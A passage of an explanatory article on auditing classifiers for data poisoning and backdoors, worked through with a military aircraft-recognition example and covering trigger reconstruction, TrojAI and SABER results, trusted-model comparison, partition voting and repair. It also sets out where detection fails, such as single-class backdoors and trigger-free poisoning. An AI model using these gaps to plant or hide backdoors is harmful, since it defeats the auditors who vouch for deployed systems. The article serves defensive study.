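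where f is the model and X is the set of clean images. The first term is low when the model gives the chosen label, and the second is low when the mask is small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

Repeating the search for every label gives 40 patterns for the aircraft model. The auditor then looks for one that is unusually small, using an anomaly index:

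$$\text{index}_t=\frac{\big|\,|m_t|-\text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the 40 sizes from their median. Suppose the median size is 60 pixels, the MAD is 8 and the pattern for "airliner" covers 16 pixels. That pattern's index is 3.7, above the limit of 2 that Wang and colleagues use, so the auditor would suspect a backdoor that leads to "airliner".

The researchers tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below the test's limit of 2. But in one face model the test also flagged 23 of the 1,282 people whose labels had no backdoor. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, the test would flag about 2.3% of clean labels, and a clean model with 40 labels would have about a 60% chance of raising at least one false alarm, though none of the clean models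 tested did. Raising the limit to 3 would cut that chance to about 5% and would still have caught all six backdoors.

The reconstructed pattern may look nothing like the real trigger. In another face model, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, while the reconstructed mask added up to only 311 and lay elsewhere in the image. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes working "triggers" for unpoisoned classes, including one for CIFAR-10 that resembled an airplane and made the model output "airplane". The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

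A backdoor on one class is harder to find this way. If the yellow square affects only the victim type, no small pattern turns all the other aircraft into airliners, and the index for "airliner" stays normal. The auditor can instead search from each type to each other type, which takes 1,560 searches rather than 40. At 14.6 seconds each, the average for one of the face models, that would take a little over six hours. Judging the results is harder, because a small pattern will turn one version of a fighter into another even in a model with no backdoor. If the victim type has no label of its own, the auditor also has to guess which images to search from.

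When the failure needs no trigger, there is no trigger to reconstruct, and Wang and colleagues exclude this case from their definition of a backdoor. The model already labels photographs of the victim type "airliner" without any pattern, but they are only 1% of the images, and the other 99% need as large a pattern as before. A search from the victim type to "airliner" would return an almost empty mask, but it requires photographs of the victim type, which the auditor could use to measure recall directly.

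### What TrojAI measured

The largest test of such methods came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their clothing but labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The programme ran in rounds from 2020, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In most rounds, research teams submitted detectors that estimated the probability that each of a set of hidden models contained a backdoor.

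Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach. The table gives its AUC in some of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list results. It shows the lowest and highest AUC when several teams have results for a round.

| Models examined | Date | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
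| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with an AUC of 0.91 can still miss many backdoored models and raise mostly false alarms. If the scores of clean and backdoored models followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 60% of the backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one delivered model in 100 had a backdoor, about eight of every nine alarms would be false.

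The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any images. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the auditor has a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, to learn from. A buyer of one unusual military classifier is unlikely to have such a collection.

The results also depended on how closely the hidden models resembled those the teams had practised on. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly in the second and fourth, although all three rounds used image classifiers. NIST, which ran the leaderboard, warns that the scores indicate performance only on the dataset tested. In two rounds that Reese and colleagues analysed, combining detectors from several teams worked better than using any one team's. An auditor with several tools should therefore probably use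 them all.

In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as backdoored by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Reese and colleagues suspect that many of these models had learned accidental shortcuts, like recognising cows by the grass behind them, but they didn't establish this. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut without poisoning anything.

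Weak backdoors were sometimes harder to find. Four detectors with perfect scores on large language models did worse on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was close to guessing. In a similar test on models that answer questions about a text, AUC typically fell by less than 0.05. The language-model result rests on very few models, but it is relevant here because a mark on an aircraft would also work as a trigger only some of the time.

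### Testing whole systems in the field

TrojAI examined models on a server, while SABER, a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, is meant to attack complete systems under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and test it on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The ground vehicles carry colour cameras and lidar, and the drone carries colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors. The team will also get different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters.

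The work is at an early stage. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the plan starts with four months of preparation, then nine months with four exercises. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. Kitware will lead development of physical attacks, which may reveal more about evasion than poisoning. DARPA says that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

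A field exercise could expose a failure that needs no trigger, but only if the exercise includes the targeted class. If a detector misses one model of tank, an exercise without that tank won't reveal the failure.

### Comparing with a trusted model

An auditor can also look for a failure that needs no trigger by training a second model on trusted data and running both models on the same photographs. The photographs don't need labels, because the auditor only counts the ones on which the models disagree.

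Suppose the buyer has 10,000 unlabelled photographs from the field, including 100 of the victim type, and the poisoned model calls 80 of those airliners. The buyer's own model, trained on far fewer images, is 80% accurate overall and recognises 70% of the victim type. If the two models make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on roughly 2,500 photographs. That averages fewer than two photographs for each of the 1,560 possible pairs of different answers, but the pair "victim type" and "airliner" will come up about 56 times. Unpoisoned models disagree mostly about aircraft that look alike, so 56 disagreements between a fighter and an airliner would need an explanation. Someone has to look at the photographs, because the count doesn't show which model is wrong.

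The trusted model needs a different supplier, different labels and a different pretrained network from the model being examined, because otherwise both may make the same mistake. An older version of the examined model is convenient but may come from the same corrupted source.

The TrojAI teams used a related comparison when they had little data. They trained several "student" models to copy the suspect model's answers, then tested statistically for differences between the students and the original. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods when data is scarce. It suits backdoors because students trained only on ordinary images are unlikely to learn the trigger. But a student would copy a failure that needs no trigger, because it would be trained on the suspect model's wrong answers for the victim type.

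The comparison can still work if the trusted training data contains no images of the victim type. The buyer's model would probably label photographs of that type as various similar fighters, and the auditor would find about 80 that the other model labels as airliners. To see this pattern, the auditor would have to group the labels into broader classes before counting.

The comparison reveals nothing if the photographs don't include the victim type. An auditor choosing photographs at random would need about 900 to be 95% sure of including at least five of a type that makes up 1% of traffic, and about 4,600 for a type that makes up 0.2%. Random sampling is rarely possible for an opponent's newest aircraft, and the photographs may not include them at all. If they don't, the auditor can only record that nobody has tested the model on that type.

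### Finding the group behind the errors

When the victim type has no label of its own, slice discovery can help find it. The auditor runs a labelled test set through a separate network, groups images with similar features, and ranks the groups by how often the suspect model gets them wrong. A person then looks at the worst groups to see what their images have in common. ClusterMatch, the method Jagielski and colleagues used to choose groups to attack, forms its groups in much the same way.

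In the classifier with ten broad classes, the poisoned model misses 58 of the 400 fighters in the test set, including all 20 of the victim type. If the auditor divided the fighters into 20 groups of 20 and one group matched the victim type exactly, the model would miss all 20 images in that group and about two in each of the others. The match will usually be less exact, but a group with 15 images of the victim type and 15 of other fighters would still have 16 or 17 misses, far above normal.

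Partial failures can be hard to tell from chance. Suppose an auditor tests 20 examples from each of 20 groups, and the normal error rate is 10%. Even if no group is poisoned, at least one will have six or more misses about 20% of the time, and seven or more about 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore be suspicious at seven misses, but a poisoned group with a recall of 75% would usually have fewer.

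Many slice discovery methods also use the errors to form the groups. These methods will find groups that look bad in any model, so the auditor has to collect new images of the suspected type and measure recall on those. If the separate network's features don't distinguish the victim type from other fighters, the classifier's errors on that type will be spread over many groups and none will stand out.

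### Letting separately trained models vote

Reese and colleagues criticise most repair methods as rules of thumb that a new attack can easily break, and call for more methods with guarantees. Deep Partition Aggregation offers a guarantee against poison, but the developer has to use it from the start of training.

The developer divides the training images into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of the pixels determines which part an image belongs to, so adding, removing or relabelling one image affects only one part. Changing an image's pixels can move it to a different part, which affects two. Each model classifies a new photograph, and the most common answer becomes the final prediction.

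Let $n_1$ be the votes for the winning answer and $n_2$ the votes for the runner-up. In the worst case, each corrupted part takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. The answer therefore can't change if r, the number of corrupted parts, satisfies

$$n_1-r>n_2+r\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

If 150 of 250 models vote for the correct type and 90 for the runner-up, r can be as high as 29, because 30 corrupted parts could produce a tie at 120 votes each. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker does, including planting a backdoor, and the developer doesn't have to find any of the poisoned images.

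The method has a serious weakness when the victim class is rare. Dividing 50,000 aircraft images into 250 parts leaves 200 images in each, of which only two on average show the victim type. About 34 of the parts will contain none, and a model trained on one of those can never identify that type. The other models have to learn a fighter's appearance from a handful of photographs. If 80 of them recognise it and 60 vote for a similar fighter, the combined answer is right but is safe against only nine corrupted parts. If the votes are reversed, the combined answer is wrong, and the guarantee means only that corrupting up to nine parts won't change it.

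| Parts | Training images per part | Victim images per part | Corrupted parts that a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 50 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10 | 24 |
| 250 | 200 | 2 | 124 |

Using fewer parts lets each model learn more but weakens the guarantee. With ten parts, five relabelled images in five different parts are enough to exceed it. In practice, those five wrong labels would hardly matter, because each affected part would still have about 49 correct ones. The guarantee greatly understates how much poison the method can survive, because it assumes that one bad image gives the attacker complete control of a model. But it does not cover larger attacks, such as the 150 relabelled fighters in the earlier example, which would fall into about 113 of 250 parts.

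Starting every model from the same pretrained network would help them learn from two photographs. But a backdoor in that network could affect all 250 models, and the guarantee would not cover that backdoor.

A buyer should ask for the guarantee separately for each class. If $T_v$ is the set of test images of the victim type, then the certified recall against r corrupted parts is

$$R_v(r)=\frac{1}{|T_v|}\sum_{x\in T_v}\mathbf{1}\big\{\text{the vote on } x \text{ is correct and } n_1-n_2>2r\big\}$$

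The average of this figure over all test images hides a rare class in the same way that overall accuracy does.

Voting also can't help once wrong labels clearly outnumber correct ones, because most of the models will then learn the same mistake.

### Repairing a model

Once an auditor has found a fault, the developer can try to repair the model instead of discarding it. If the fault is a backdoor, the developer can add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. The developer can also remove the neurons that respond to the trigger.

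TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity. If ASR is the attack success rate and ACC the accuracy on clean images, then

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{ASR_{before}-ASR_{after}}{ASR_{before}}\times\frac{ACC_{after}}{ACC_{before}}$$

In a 2024 round on image classifiers, pruning the parameters scored 0.52. The triggers still worked 24% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 71% for backdoored models and only 51% for models that never had a backdoor. A method from the research institute SRI, which corrects the network's internal values for each image as it arrives, reduced the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The method had learned from 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and few buyers could collect a comparable set of aircraft classifiers.

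The more recent Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) gave similarly mixed results. Its score was the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal. The winning team scored 91% overall but only 76% on its weakest task, and that 76% could mean a fully useful model with a removal score of just 58%.

Fidelity can also hide a failure that the repair itself causes. Suppose a repair lowers the aircraft backdoor's success rate from 95% to 5% and overall accuracy from 92% to 91.5%. Fidelity is then 0.94, which looks excellent. But half a point of accuracy is 50 test images, and all 50 could be photographs of the victim type. In that case, the repair would have removed the backdoor but halved the number of victim test images that the model classifies correctly.

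Selective amnesia, another method from TrojAI, shows how this could happen. The developer retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its normal task. The developer then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled images. If that set has no photographs of a rare fighter, the model has little chance of relearning to recognise that fighter.

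A developer can repair a failure that has no trigger by giving the model enough correct examples. If the training data is available, correcting the wrong labels takes far less work than adding enough correct ones to outnumber them. With 150 of the 500 fighter images mislabelled, the developer would have to add 2,500 correctly labelled photographs of the fighter to reduce the share of wrong labels from 30% to 5%. A buyer without the training data needs trusted photographs of the victim type to make the repair. The buyer can then continue training the finished model on these, mixed with photographs of other types so that the model still recognises those.

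### Checking that recall has returned

A repaired model should be tested on photographs that were not used to find or correct the fault. The test photographs should also show different aircraft in different places from the new training photographs, because the model may have learned only those photographs.

An ordinary acceptance test rejects a model only if there is good evidence that recall is too low, so a small test set makes it easy to pass. After a known failure, the buyer should accept the model only if there is good evidence that recall is high enough. To be 95% sure that recall on the victim type is above 80%, the buyer can test the model on 100 new photographs of that type and allow at most 13 misses. A model with a true recall of 80% would pass less than 5% of the time, and one with a true recall of 90% would pass 88% of the time. With only 20 photographs, the model would have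 to recognise every one, and a model with 90% recall would do so only 12% of the time.

The buyer should then measure every other class again, since the repair may have changed those too.

The retest is less conclusive for a backdoor. The buyer can add the reconstructed trigger to new photographs and check that it no longer works, but the attacker's real trigger may differ from it in size, colour and position. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that traces of the backdoor may remain after any of these repairs. If the training data is available and someone has found the marked images in it, removing them and retraining from a trusted starting point avoids relying on such a repair.
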